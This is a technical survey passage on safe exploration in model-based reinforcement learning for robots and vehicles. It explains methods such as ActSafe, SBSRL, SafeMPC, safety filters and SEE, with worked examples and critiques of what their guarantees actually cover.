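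In step 4 the computer also has to predict where a policy will take the machine. It uses the plausible model under which the policy would yield the most information. This optimism is harmless because the computer chooses only among safe policies. It also helps the computer learn, as *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* explains for a related method. The machine either reaches the uncertain states and records data there, or ends up somewhere else, which reveals an error in the model used for the plan.

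### What the theorem promises

Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. They assume Gaussian noise, a given initial safe set, and known bounds on how fast the cost and dynamics can change and on the smoothness of the dynamics.

They also prove that the final policy's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy reachable in $H$ expansions, once the number of episodes satisfies

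$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\ \ge\ \frac{(H+1)\,T^6K}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the most information the data could provide, $\beta$ is the width of the error bounds in standard deviations, and $K$ collects the remaining constants. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by at least four. With 20 steps, $T^6$ is 64 million. The theorem shows that learning will finish, but its bound is too large for an engineer to use in planning a week of trials.

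### ActSafe in simulation

As and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is difficult to implement when states and actions are continuous, so they tested simplified versions that omit the expansion through neighbouring policies and check each candidate's cost directly.

With Gaussian processes, the planner simulates several trajectories for each candidate plan and uses the highest cost among them. It draws a new model error at every step of each trajectory, so the errors partly cancel and the highest simulated cost can be well below the true worst case.

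The tests used a pendulum with a limit on its speed of rotation, and a cart balancing a pole with a limit on how far the cart could move. After ten episodes of exploration, the program used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe stayed within the limits while learning. A version that planned with the average model exceeded them, and so did OPAX, a method that explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's final reward was lower than theirs because of its caution.

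For robots that learn from images, As and colleagues developed ActSafe, which trains an ensemble of Dreamer-style world models and replaces the worst case with a penalty on their disagreement. They set the penalty's weight by hand. In each Safety Gym run, they did not count violations during the first 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the training budget). They reason that an engineer could collect such data under supervision. After this period, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other methods, including a version of SafeDreamer, but slightly lower reward than the best of them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about safety in a robot's first minutes of learning.

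The experiments with sparse rewards tested whether caution stalls learning. On three tasks in which the robot received almost no reward until it neared its goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that only pursued the reward, and it exceeded the budget once. On a cart-pole task with similarly sparse rewards, neither the reward-seeking version nor one that acted at random learned anything useful.

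Safety limits can speed up exploration. On the same cart-pole task, ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough within a million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller region to explore and so found the rewarding states sooner.

The choice of optimiser also mattered, because a cautious constraint protects the robot only if the optimiser enforces it. ActSafe uses a logarithmic barrier, a term that grows without limit as a policy approaches the budget. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a common alternative, the robot exceeded the budget during learning, even though the penalty and initial data were the same.

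### Sampling whole models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that such simplifications lose the original guarantee. Its method, SBSRL, also replaces the full set of plausible models with a manageable number, but its proof accounts for this replacement.

Before learning starts, the algorithm draws $M$ complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process. Each sample keeps its errors throughout every rollout, so one that predicts poor grip does so from start to finish. After each episode, the algorithm compares the samples with the new error bounds and moves any value outside them to the nearest bound. For example, if a sample predicts a turn rate of 6 at some input where the new bounds are 3 and 4, the algorithm changes the prediction to 4. If the true value is 3.3, the error falls from 2.7 to 0.7. As long as the bounds contain the true value, this change cannot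 increase the error.

The next policy is the solution to

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\ \text{ for all } m,\qquad J_s(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_\sigma^n .$$

The chosen policy maximizes expected reward under the average model $\mu_n$, subject to two conditions. Its cost must stay below a reduced budget under each of the $M$ sampled models $f_n^m$. It must also encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, measured by $J_s$, the expected sum of the model's standard deviations along its trajectory.

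The budget has to shrink because no sample will match the true dynamics exactly. If one sample is within $\zeta$ of the truth in every state variable and at every input, its expected cost differs from the real one by at most

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

with $d_x$ state variables and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_w$. An error at one step can affect all the costs that follow, up to $TC_{\max}$, and there are $T$ steps at which it can happen. More noise makes the bound smaller, because noise blurs the difference between two nearly equal predictions. A policy that costs at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ under the close sample costs at most $d$ in reality.

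The guarantee fails only if no sample is close enough or the error bounds are wrong. Each event has probability at most $\delta$, so all policies stay within the budget with probability at least $1-2\delta$. As with ActSafe, the budget limits expected cost.

The starting policy always stays available, because the adjusted samples stay within the range for which the engineers knew it was safe. Only the exploration condition can become impossible to meet. When it does, every policy that passes the safety test leads through well-understood states, and the computer drops the condition and picks the policy with the highest reward. The paper proves that this happens after finitely many episodes, though its constant contains a factor of $T^6$, like ActSafe's.

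### How many samples the proof needs

Prajapat and colleagues used the *small-ball exponent* $\phi(\zeta)$ to determine how large $M$ has to be for one sample to be close to the truth. The exponent is defined so that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of the prior guess at every input with probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$.

The true dynamics may differ from the prior guess, by an amount that the constant $B$ limits. This reduces the probability by a factor of at most $e^{-B^2/2}$. All $d_x$ state variables have to match at once, so a sample is close with probability at least

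$$p=e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}.$$

All $M$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. For this to be no more than $\delta$, we need

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

The table gives the result for $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and an assumed exponent of 1.

| State variables | Chance that one sample is close | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25% | about 1,200 |
| 7 | 0.003% | about 109,000 |
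| 45 | $5\times10^{-30}$ | about $6\times10^{29}$ |

A computer can simulate 1,200 models, but no computer can simulate $6\times10^{29}$.

Even these numbers are optimistic. An exponent of 1 means that 37% of random functions stay within $\zeta$ everywhere. The prior standard deviation at any single input can then be at most about twice $\zeta$, so the engineers would already have to know the dynamics almost to the required precision. For a system with four state variables, 20 steps, costs of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.01 and a starting policy that is 0.2 below the budget, $\zeta$ has to be less than 0.0000025, or 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre for a position measured in metres.

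The exponent grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. For the similarity function used by PILCO, Prajapat and colleagues cite an upper limit on the exponent proportional to $(\ln(1/\zeta))^{1+d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the model. With an exponent of 10 instead of 1, the system with four state variables would need about $5\times10^{18}$ samples.

The formula is demanding because it covers every function that the assumptions allow, however unlikely. Scenario optimisation, an older approach, assumes that the true dynamics come from the same distribution as the samples. If they did, and the policy were fixed before 30 samples were drawn, the true cost would have only a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding the highest sampled cost. Searching for a policy that performs well on those samples raises that chance, but the comparison may explain why a few samples often suffice in practice. Prajapat and colleagues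 reject the assumption because the true dynamics are fixed, and an engineer has no reason to think they are a typical draw.

### A bonus or a minimum

Many methods encourage exploration by maximising the reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the uncertainty along the path. SBSRL instead requires at least a minimum amount of uncertainty. Suppose the workshop car has three safe policies to choose from.

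| Policy | Reward | Uncertainty along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Usual drive with gentle braking | 10 | 0.1 |
| Usual drive with one hard stop | 8 | 1 |
| Swerving about in an open corner | 2 | 3 |

The hard stop is the useful experiment. With a bonus, the planner chooses it only if $\lambda$ is between about 2.2 and 3. It chooses the usual drive if $\lambda$ is smaller and the corner if $\lambda$ is larger. ActSafe would also choose the corner in its first stage, since it ignores the reward. With a minimum of 0.5, the planner chooses the hard stop, which has the highest reward of the policies that qualify. If the usual drive were already informative enough, the minimum would change nothing.

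An engineer still has to choose the minimum. At 2, the car would swerve about in the corner, and above 3 no policy would qualify, so exploration would end at once. The theory prescribes a value, but the SBSRL paper calls that value difficult to estimate in practice and sets the minimum by trial. On the pendulum, a minimum that was too high stopped applying early, and the program then behaved as if it had none. A very low one slowed learning. At least in theory, a poor choice affects only the speed of learning and the final reward, because the safety condition applies separately.

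In the same task, SBSRL found a good policy in fewer episodes than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before pursuing the reward. The minimum made little difference in the first episode because the drive with the highest reward was already informative.

### Pendulum and cart-pole

The main safety test used the same two systems as ActSafe's, with 30 samples and five random seeds. The cart-pole runs started from recorded data, while the pendulum runs had none. SBSRL stayed within the limits in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limits only to the average model exceeded them on both systems.

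Thirty samples are far fewer than the proof requires. With four state variables and the generous assumptions above, the chance that at least one of 30 samples is close enough is only 7%. The main tests also drew a new error at every step, as ActSafe's did, and the proof does not cover this.

A separate comparison included samples that stayed the same throughout learning, as the proof requires. These also led to no violations, with similar rewards. Drawing new samples from the updated Gaussian process after each episode led to small violations on the cart-pole. In all of these tests, the planner subtracted a fixed penalty from plans that exceeded the limits instead of excluding them. The results support planning with several models, but they cannot confirm the guarantee because the tests did not meet its conditions.

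### Five networks and a race car

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so for larger problems SBSRL uses an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network replaces one sampled model, and the policy has to meet the budget under all five. The paper describes this version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. The probability that one of the five networks is close to the truth is unknown, and if all of them continue the straight line from the slow laps, the impossible swerve will meet the budget under every network.

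The researchers tested this version in simulation on five tasks, including a race car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained five starting models on recorded data and ran each five times. SBSRL stayed within the budget on all tasks, whereas ordinary MBPO exceeded it on some. On the cart-pole, using more than five networks widened the safety margin and slightly reduced the reward.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. A computer sent the car 60 commands per second, and cameras around the room tracked it. Seven numbers describe the car's state, but the commands and measurements arrive late, so the model also received recent measurements and commands, for 45 numbers in all. If the proof applied with one state variable for each of the 45 numbers, it would require the $6\times10^{29}$ samples in the table. If only the seven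 state numbers had to match, it would still require about 109,000 samples, compared with the five networks used for the car.

The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The researchers first trained the networks on 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes, of driving by a safe but slow policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and they repeated the experiment with three seeds. SBSRL improved on the slow policy's reward and kept the cost within the budget throughout. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

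This is encouraging because the car was fast, its measurements arrived late and it could hit something. But three runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 63% per run. The published curves also average the three runs, which can hide a bad episode in one of them. The car also began with help from the slow policy, which protected it during the first seven minutes, when its own model would have been least reliable.

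### Safe policies that a learner may never reach

Some safe policies can't be reached through a series of small changes that are each safe. Suppose a shaft vibrates dangerously only when it turns 40 to 60 times a second, and accelerating quickly through this range does no harm. Holding the shaft at 30 turns a second is safe, and so is holding it at 70, which does more work. A learner that starts at 30 and raises the speed a little in each episode has to stop at 40, because it would have to run the shaft at speeds such as 50 before it got to 70.

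The theorems behind SBSRL and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* guarantee a nearly optimal result only among *connected* policies, which can be changed gradually into a starting policy without passing through an unsafe one. According to the second paper, a learner cannot, in general, discover disconnected policies by running only safe ones. ActSafe's guarantee is similarly limited to what a chain of small expansions can reach.

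Whether a gap exists depends on which policies the machine may use. A car that always drives at the same speed cannot change gradually from passing the block on the left to passing it on the right, because some policy in between would drive it into the block. If it may also change its speed, it can pass on the left more and more slowly until it stays at the starting line, change its steering there, and then pass on the right at gradually increasing speed. Every policy along the way is safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot do this because it cannot stop in the air.

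The size of the safety margin can also determine whether groups of allowed policies are connected. Suppose the budget is 1 and every gradual change between two groups passes through a policy with an expected cost of 0.9. A margin of 0.2 limits the learner to policies that cost at most 0.8, which separates the groups, while a margin of 0.05 raises the limit to 0.95 and connects them. SBSRL's margin has to cover both the remaining error in the model and the distance between the closest sampled model and the true one, so more episodes and more samples can reduce the margin enough to connect the groups.

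A learner may still get across a gap, because SBSRL requires a new policy to pass the test under every sampled model but not to resemble an old policy. If the model learns enough about the tyres from driving on the left of the block, and the floor on the right is the same, driving on the right may pass the test under every sampled model. The car could then switch sides between episodes without trying the policies in between. This works only if data from one side also apply to the other. On the shaft, records from below 40 turns a second may show neither the vibration nor the speed at which it ends.

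## Keeping a way back to safety

ActSafe and SBSRL test a whole policy before each episode. A machine that replans many times a second can instead test each action. It may take an action only if it could still return afterwards to a *safe set*, a set of states from which some known way of acting keeps it safe from then on. For the workshop car, the safe set might contain every state in which the car is stationary or moving slowly in open space. The car may leave this set to drive fast and record new data, provided it always has a return plan that works under every plausible model. It carries out this plan only if it doesn't find a better one in time.

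### Planning the return before leaving

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMPC. Engineers supply a rough physical model of the machine, a safe set, and a backup controller that never breaks the safety limits once the machine is in that set. A Gaussian process learns the difference between the rough model and the real machine. At every step, the computer does the following:

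1. It searches for a sequence of $T$ actions that leads back to the safe set. For each candidate sequence, it calculates a region for every future step that contains the machine's state under all plausible models.
2. A sequence qualifies if all its regions lie within the safety limits and the last one lies entirely inside the safe set.
3. If the search succeeds, the computer stores the sequence as the new return plan and carries out its first action.
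4. If the search fails, the computer carries out the next action of the old return plan and adds the backup controller to the end.
5. It records what happened and updates the model.

Suppose the car has a return plan of four actions and carries out the first. If the next search fails, the car carries out the second action of the same plan. If every later search fails too, the car is back in the safe set after the fourth action, and the backup controller takes over. A failed search is therefore harmless, even if it failed only because the computer ran out of time.

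Koller and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the safe set stays within its limits for its whole operating time with probability at least $1-\delta$. Many control methods limit the probability of a violation only at each step, so the total risk they allow grows with operating time.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a calibrated model, known bounds on how fast the dynamics change, and exact measurements of the current state. An earlier version, a 2018 conference paper, also required that the machine never leave the safe set under the backup controller. The later version lets it leave, as long as it breaks no limits.

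### Regions that outgrow the safe set

SafeMPC's regions are ellipsoids, which are stretched or flattened spheres. To get from one region to the next, the computer moves the ellipsoid according to a linear approximation of the dynamics, then enlarges it to cover the errors of the model and of the approximation. With a single state variable, the region is an interval, and its half-width $r_t$ grows according to

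$$r_{t+1}=|A|\,r_t+\beta\sigma+L_g r_t+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}r_t^2 .$$

Here $A$ is the slope of the rough model, $\beta\sigma$ is the error bound of the Gaussian process, and $L_g$ limits how fast the unknown part of the dynamics can change. The last term accounts for the curvature of the rough model.

In this example, the car's sideways position is the only variable, and the safe set extends 30 cm to either side of the lane's centre. We set $A=1$ and $L_g=0.2$, with no curvature. The table gives the half-width in centimetres for two values of the error bound.

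| Steps in the plan | Bound 10 cm | Bound 3 cm | Bound 10 cm, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 6.6 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 10.9 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 53.7 | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 27.7 |

If the bound is 10 cm, as it might be early in learning, a plan can have at most two steps to qualify. At 3 cm, it can have up to six. If the bound exceeded 30 cm, no plan would qualify, and the car would have to stay with its backup controller and learn from the data it could collect that way. Prajapat and colleagues pointed out that step-by-step regions like these are also larger than necessary, because they allow a different worst-case model at each step.

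The last column assumes that the car steers back towards the planned path whenever it drifts off, which reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.7. Koller and colleagues include such corrections in their plans, which considerably improved performance in their experiments. But corrections leave less steering for the manoeuvre, because the total steering command has to stay within its limits everywhere in the region.

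Koller and colleagues tested different plan lengths on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. The model started with 25 records from inside the safe set. With one-step plans, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, and the model soon stopped learning anything new. Longer plans gave less information at first, because the predicted regions were too large, but later overtook the shorter ones. Four steps worked best overall, while five were still too cautious. The researchers suggest lengthening the plans as the model improves.

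### Crashes with and without a return plan

A return plan needs to cover only a short emergency manoeuvre, but the task itself can require planning further ahead, as when a racing driver chooses a line through a bend. SafeMPC therefore plans two trajectories, a short one back to the safe set and a longer one for the task. Both must begin with the same action.

Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole to a goal 40 cm before the end of its rail. The model started with no data. Each setting had six learning runs of eight episodes. The comparison method used the same kind of model and approximate probability limits, but had no plan for returning to safety.

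| Steps in the task plan | Failed episodes, no return plan | Failed episodes, two-step return plan | Final cost, no return plan | Final cost, two-step return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest task plan, the return plan prevented all failures and raised the cost by only 7%. The cost measures how far the cart stayed from the goal, averaged over successful episodes only. Without a return plan, the cart seems to have failed with five-step task plans because they were too short for the computer to detect danger in time, and with 15-step plans because the computer sometimes found no acceptable plan and had no backup.

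The test was easier than a real first trial, because the researchers designed the backup controller using the cart's true equations. They also set $\beta$ to 2 instead of the larger value that the theory may require, so the theorem does not explain the absence of failures. Six learning runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 39% per run.

### Enlarging the safe set

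SafeMPC needs a safe set to be given in advance. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from a small safe set and enlarges it. Its safe sets are *regions of attraction*. If a machine starts in a policy's region of attraction, the policy keeps it there and eventually brings it to a target state. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the region contains the tilts small enough for the motor to bring the pendulum upright.

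To find such a region, control engineers use a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of the ground around the bottom of a valley. If the policy reduces $v$ at every step from all states with $v\le c$, those states form a region of attraction. A mechanical system's energy is often a suitable $v$.

With a learned model, the computer has to show that $v$ falls under every plausible model. It can check only a finite grid of states, so it also needs a margin for the states in between. The condition at each grid point is

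$$v(\mu(x,u))+L_v\beta\sigma(x,u)\ <\ v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\tau .$$

The left side is the highest plausible value of $v$ after the next step. $L_v$ limits how fast $v$ can change, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and

$$L_{\Delta v}=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change.

Suppose the policy removes 20% of the car's sideways offset at every step, and $v$ is the size of that offset. Then $L_v=L_f=1$, $L_\pi=0.2$ and $L_{\Delta v}=2.2$. At an offset of 20 cm, $v$ falls by 4 cm. With $\tau=1$ cm, the check subtracts 2.2 cm from this to allow for states between grid points, so it succeeds if the model's error bound is below 1.8 cm. At 10 cm, $v$ falls by only 2 cm, and the check fails even with a perfect model. A grid ten times finer fixes this, but very close to the target the fall is too small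 for any grid. There the method assumes that its initial policy is safe.

The algorithm picks the policy with the largest region it can verify, takes measurements at uncertain states and actions inside that region, updates the model and repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every region the algorithm verifies lies within the true region of attraction. In an illustrative example, the algorithm reached the largest safe set after 30 measurements. They also trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during learning.

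The theory assumes that researchers can take a measurement at any safe state they choose. On a real machine, they would have to reset it to that state or steer it there precisely, which is difficult while its dynamics are partly unknown. The grid is also a limitation because it grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 grid points, and the workshop car with five needs ten billion.

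### Correcting another learner's actions

A safety filter corrects only dangerous actions, which keeps safety separate from learning. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced a predictive version in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). Like SafeMPC, it uses model predictive control to check whether the machine could stay safe after a proposed action.

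Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later noted, in *Predictive control barrier functions*, that even small departures from the model's assumptions can make such filters fail. For example, an unexpected push might move the car to a state from which no return plan meets the filter's requirements, so the filter has no safe action to offer. They add a second planning problem with softer limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works. Because these limits are soft, the machine may break them on the way back. They demonstrated the method in numerical examples.

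The separation can also hinder learning. Koller and colleagues illustrate this with a machine at position 0 that can stay or move one place left or right. The left position is unsafe but has a reward of 2, and the right position is safe and has a reward of 1. A learner that ignores safety proposes moving left. The closest safe action is to stay, so a filter that makes the smallest possible correction keeps the machine at 0 forever. SafeMPC searches for reward only among actions that leave a way back, so it would move right.

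Yang and colleagues add that the hand-designed limits in most filters restrict the learner too much. But a filter can make a learning algorithm safer without changing it, which is useful when engineers have already chosen the algorithm for other reasons.

### Filters for robots that predict images

A filter that relies on a learned model can miss dangers that are absent from the training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on images of a simulated car but included no drives into one of the two forbidden areas. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would allow the car to drive in.

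Their method, UNISafe, treats very uncertain predictions as failures. Let $\ell(z)$ be the predicted safety margin of a latent state $z$, with negative values meaning failure, and let $u$ be the uncertainty of the prediction that led to it. UNISafe replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\ell=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.3$, $u=0.8$ and $\kappa=1$, the new margin is −0.5, so the apparently safe prediction counts as a failure.

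The computer then looks for the course of action whose lowest margin is as high as possible. Apart from a discount factor, the resulting value of a state is

$$V(z_t)=\min\{\tilde\ell_t,\ \max_a V(z_{t+1})\}.$$

If $V$ is negative, every course of action leads to a known failure or to a prediction too uncertain to trust. When another policy proposes an action, the computer predicts the next state. If $V$ at that state is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to keep $V$ high takes over.

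UNISafe measures uncertainty from the current state and action together. The predicted state alone would not reveal the problem, since the imagined car ends up in a familiar place. The researchers set the threshold $\varepsilon$ with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out data. For example, they could calculate one uncertainty score for each of 99 held-out recordings and choose the 95th lowest as $\varepsilon$. A new recording of the same kind would then score at or below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least 95%.

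Setting the threshold on held-out data limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that unfamiliar ones will exceed the threshold, because the held-out data contain none. If all members of the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, the filter will still accept it.

The researchers tested UNISafe on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on hardware. In one, a person remotely controlled a robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower without toppling it. They report that the filter detected risks early and reliably prevented failures, even though the training data covered only some situations. Training the filter requires recordings with labelled failures, so it cannot protect a robot that has not yet collected any data.

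### Learning in one continuous drive

SafeMPC's cart and SBSRL's race car started every episode from a known safe position. SageDynX, the algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, learns without such resets. It alternates between planning and driving as follows:

1. The computer calculates the highest reward that any plausible model would allow.
2. Among the policies that are safe under every plausible model, it finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward.
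3. If the two rewards are close enough, the car returns to the safe set, and the computer keeps that policy.
4. Otherwise, the computer looks for a plan that is safe under every plausible model, ends in the safe set and leads through an uncertain state under at least one of these models.
5. The car follows this plan until it has recorded something informative. The computer then updates the model and makes a new plan from the car's current position.

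Suppose the highest plausible reward is 10, the guaranteed reward is 7, and the permitted difference is 0.5. The car has to keep exploring because the difference is 3. If further data lower the highest plausible reward to 8.4 and raise the guaranteed reward to 8.1, the car can stop, even if the model is still poor in a corner of the workshop that no good route passes through.

Because the model's errors can take the car away from the state it was heading for, the computer aims for an uncertainty $\varepsilon_d$ that is higher than the level $\varepsilon_c$ at which a record counts as informative:

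$$\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon_c+L_w(\varepsilon_c+\tilde\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k .$$

$L$ and $L_w$ limit how fast the dynamics and the model's uncertainty can change, $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $\tilde\eta$ is the largest possible disturbance. With $\varepsilon_c=1$ cm, $L=1$, $L_w=0.1$, 20 steps and no disturbances, $\varepsilon_d$ is 6.7 cm. Disturbances of up to 1 cm raise it to 12.5 cm. Without disturbances, increasing $L$ to 1.2 raises $\varepsilon_d$ to 64 cm, so the target uncertainty in a plan may have to exceed half a metre to guarantee recording an uncertainty of 1 cm.

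The paper proves that, with high probability, the car stays safe throughout and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The final policy is then close to the best one in the connected set of safe policies. Halving $\varepsilon_c$ at least quadruples the bound on the number of rounds. Engineers can choose how far the policy may fall short of the optimum, but the smallest gap they can choose is proportional to the disturbances. The proof also requires a known maximum disturbance, a safe set in which the car can move between any two states, and a model that is already accurate to within $\varepsilon_c$ inside that set.

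The researchers simulated a drone following a heart-shaped path in disturbed air and a racing car following a track. The drone had six state variables and the car had four. They compared SageDynX with two other controllers. One never updated its model, and the other explored before starting the task, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much distance from the path of a perfectly informed controller as the other two did. This result supports exploring while pursuing the task, but it measures tracking, not safety.

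### How far the safe zone can grow

A better model shows more actions to be safe, and taking those actions provides data that improve the model further. Yang and colleagues studied where this process ends. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), keeps a list of possible next states for every combination of state and action. It repeats two steps:

1. It finds the largest feasible zone of state-action pairs, which must be safe whichever listed outcomes occur.
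2. The machine tries every pair in this zone. The computer deletes the outcomes that did not occur, then deletes any outcomes outside the zone that would require the dynamics to change faster than a known limit $L$.

For example, suppose one action takes the machine to position 10, and a second action, one unit from the first, could lead anywhere from 7 to 13. If $L=1.73$, the second action must lead to a position within 1.73 of 10. On a grid of whole numbers, only 9, 10 and 11 remain possible.

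Yang and colleagues prove that the lists never grow and the zone never shrinks. Once both stop changing, the process has reached what they call an equilibrium, and no further safe exploration is possible without more prior knowledge. The process always reaches equilibrium on a finite grid, but the final zone can be smaller than the truly safe one, as it was in two of their three simulations.

| Task | Rounds | Share of the truly safe zone found |
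|---|---|---|
| Cart without friction | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The machine violated no limits, but it started with favourable prior knowledge. The researchers centred the initial lists on the true outcomes, and for the cart and the pendulum they also supplied the exact dynamics near the resting state. Without those dynamics, the cart found only 0.04% of its safe zone.

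The choice of $L$ mattered just as much. The table shows what happened when they overestimated it for the cart.

| Assumed limit $L$ | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

Overestimating the limit by 10% did no harm, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. The grid may partly explain this sudden change. In the example with position 10, a limit of 1.90 allows the same three outcomes as 1.73, but 2.00 also allows 8 and 12. For the pendulum, raising $L$ from 3 to 4 reduced the share from 52% to 9%. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and gradually lowering it, but never below the true one, though an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

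### Computing time

SEE is also impractical for machines with many variables. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding every impossible outcome, so Yang and colleagues use an approximation that may leave some on the lists. Even with this approximation, the computing time can grow in proportion to $N^3M^3$, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs and $M$ is the largest number of outcomes on any list. The cart has 6,355 pairs with up to 13 outcomes each, which gives about $6\times10^{14}$ operations in the worst case.

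If each of the workshop car's state and action variables takes only 20 values, there are 1.28 billion state-action pairs. Even with a single outcome per pair, the worst case is about $2\times10^{27}$ operations, which would take 66 billion years at a billion operations a second. Yang and colleagues suggest representing the zone and the lists with neural networks, but they did not test this, and errors in the networks could undermine the guarantee.

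SafeMPC and SageDynX avoid the grid by examining only the states that a plan might reach. They can do this because engineers give them a safe set in advance. SageDynX needed about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor and a graphics card to plan each sequence of actions for the simulated car. That is fast enough for the workshop car's ten commands a second, but too slow to replan for each of the 60 commands a second that SBSRL's race car received. SafeMPC spends most of its computing time calculating the Gaussian process's uncertainty along each plan, so Koller and colleagues limited the Gaussian process to the 150 most informative records.

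## Starting from simulators, recorded data and cautious policies

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a cart, starting with an empty model but with a backup controller derived from the cart's true equations. Engineers rarely know those equations, but they are more likely to have a pilot who can fly the machine, recordings of its past operation, a roughly correct simulator, or a slow policy that has never caused a collision. Any of these can replace part of the dangerous early phase of learning, but none covers every situation the learner will meet.

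### Letting a teacher explore

In 2002, Kearns and Singh published E³, an algorithm that deliberately drives a system into states whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such exploration would crash a helicopter and might blow up a chemical plant. They proposed to learn from a teacher instead:

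1. A teacher performs the task several times while the computer records the states and actions.
2. The computer fits a dynamics model to all the records so far and finds the best policy under that model.
3. The machine runs this policy several times. If its average reward is close to the teacher's, learning ends.
4. Otherwise, the computer adds the new records to the old ones and returns to step 2.

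The algorithm never explores on purpose. Every policy it runs is its best current attempt at the task.

The proof uses a result called the simulation lemma. Suppose a policy stays among well-modelled states and actions for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\eta$. For those states and actions, let the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states be at most $\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps with rewards of up to $R_{\max}$, the real and predicted returns then differ by at most

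$$H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}.$$

With 20 steps, rewards of up to 1, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\eta=0.005$, the difference is at most 0.14. If a policy is certain to leave the familiar states, $\eta$ is 1 and the bound exceeds 20, so it barely constrains the real return.

After enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's return accurately. The planner could choose the teacher's policy, so the policy it does choose must have a predicted return at least as high. If that policy turns out much worse on the machine, the model overestimated its return. By the lemma, the policy must then have a real chance of reaching poorly modelled states, and the data recorded while running it improve the model there. This can happen only a limited number of times. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the final policy is nearly as good as the teacher's or better, and that the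 number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the number of states. For a class of systems with continuous states, it grows at most polynomially with the number of state variables.

The theorem limits the number of failed policies, but not the harm they do. The proof depends on failures because they supply the missing data. Step 3 runs each policy several times to measure its average reward, so a policy that hits the block could hit it repeatedly before the computer refits the model.

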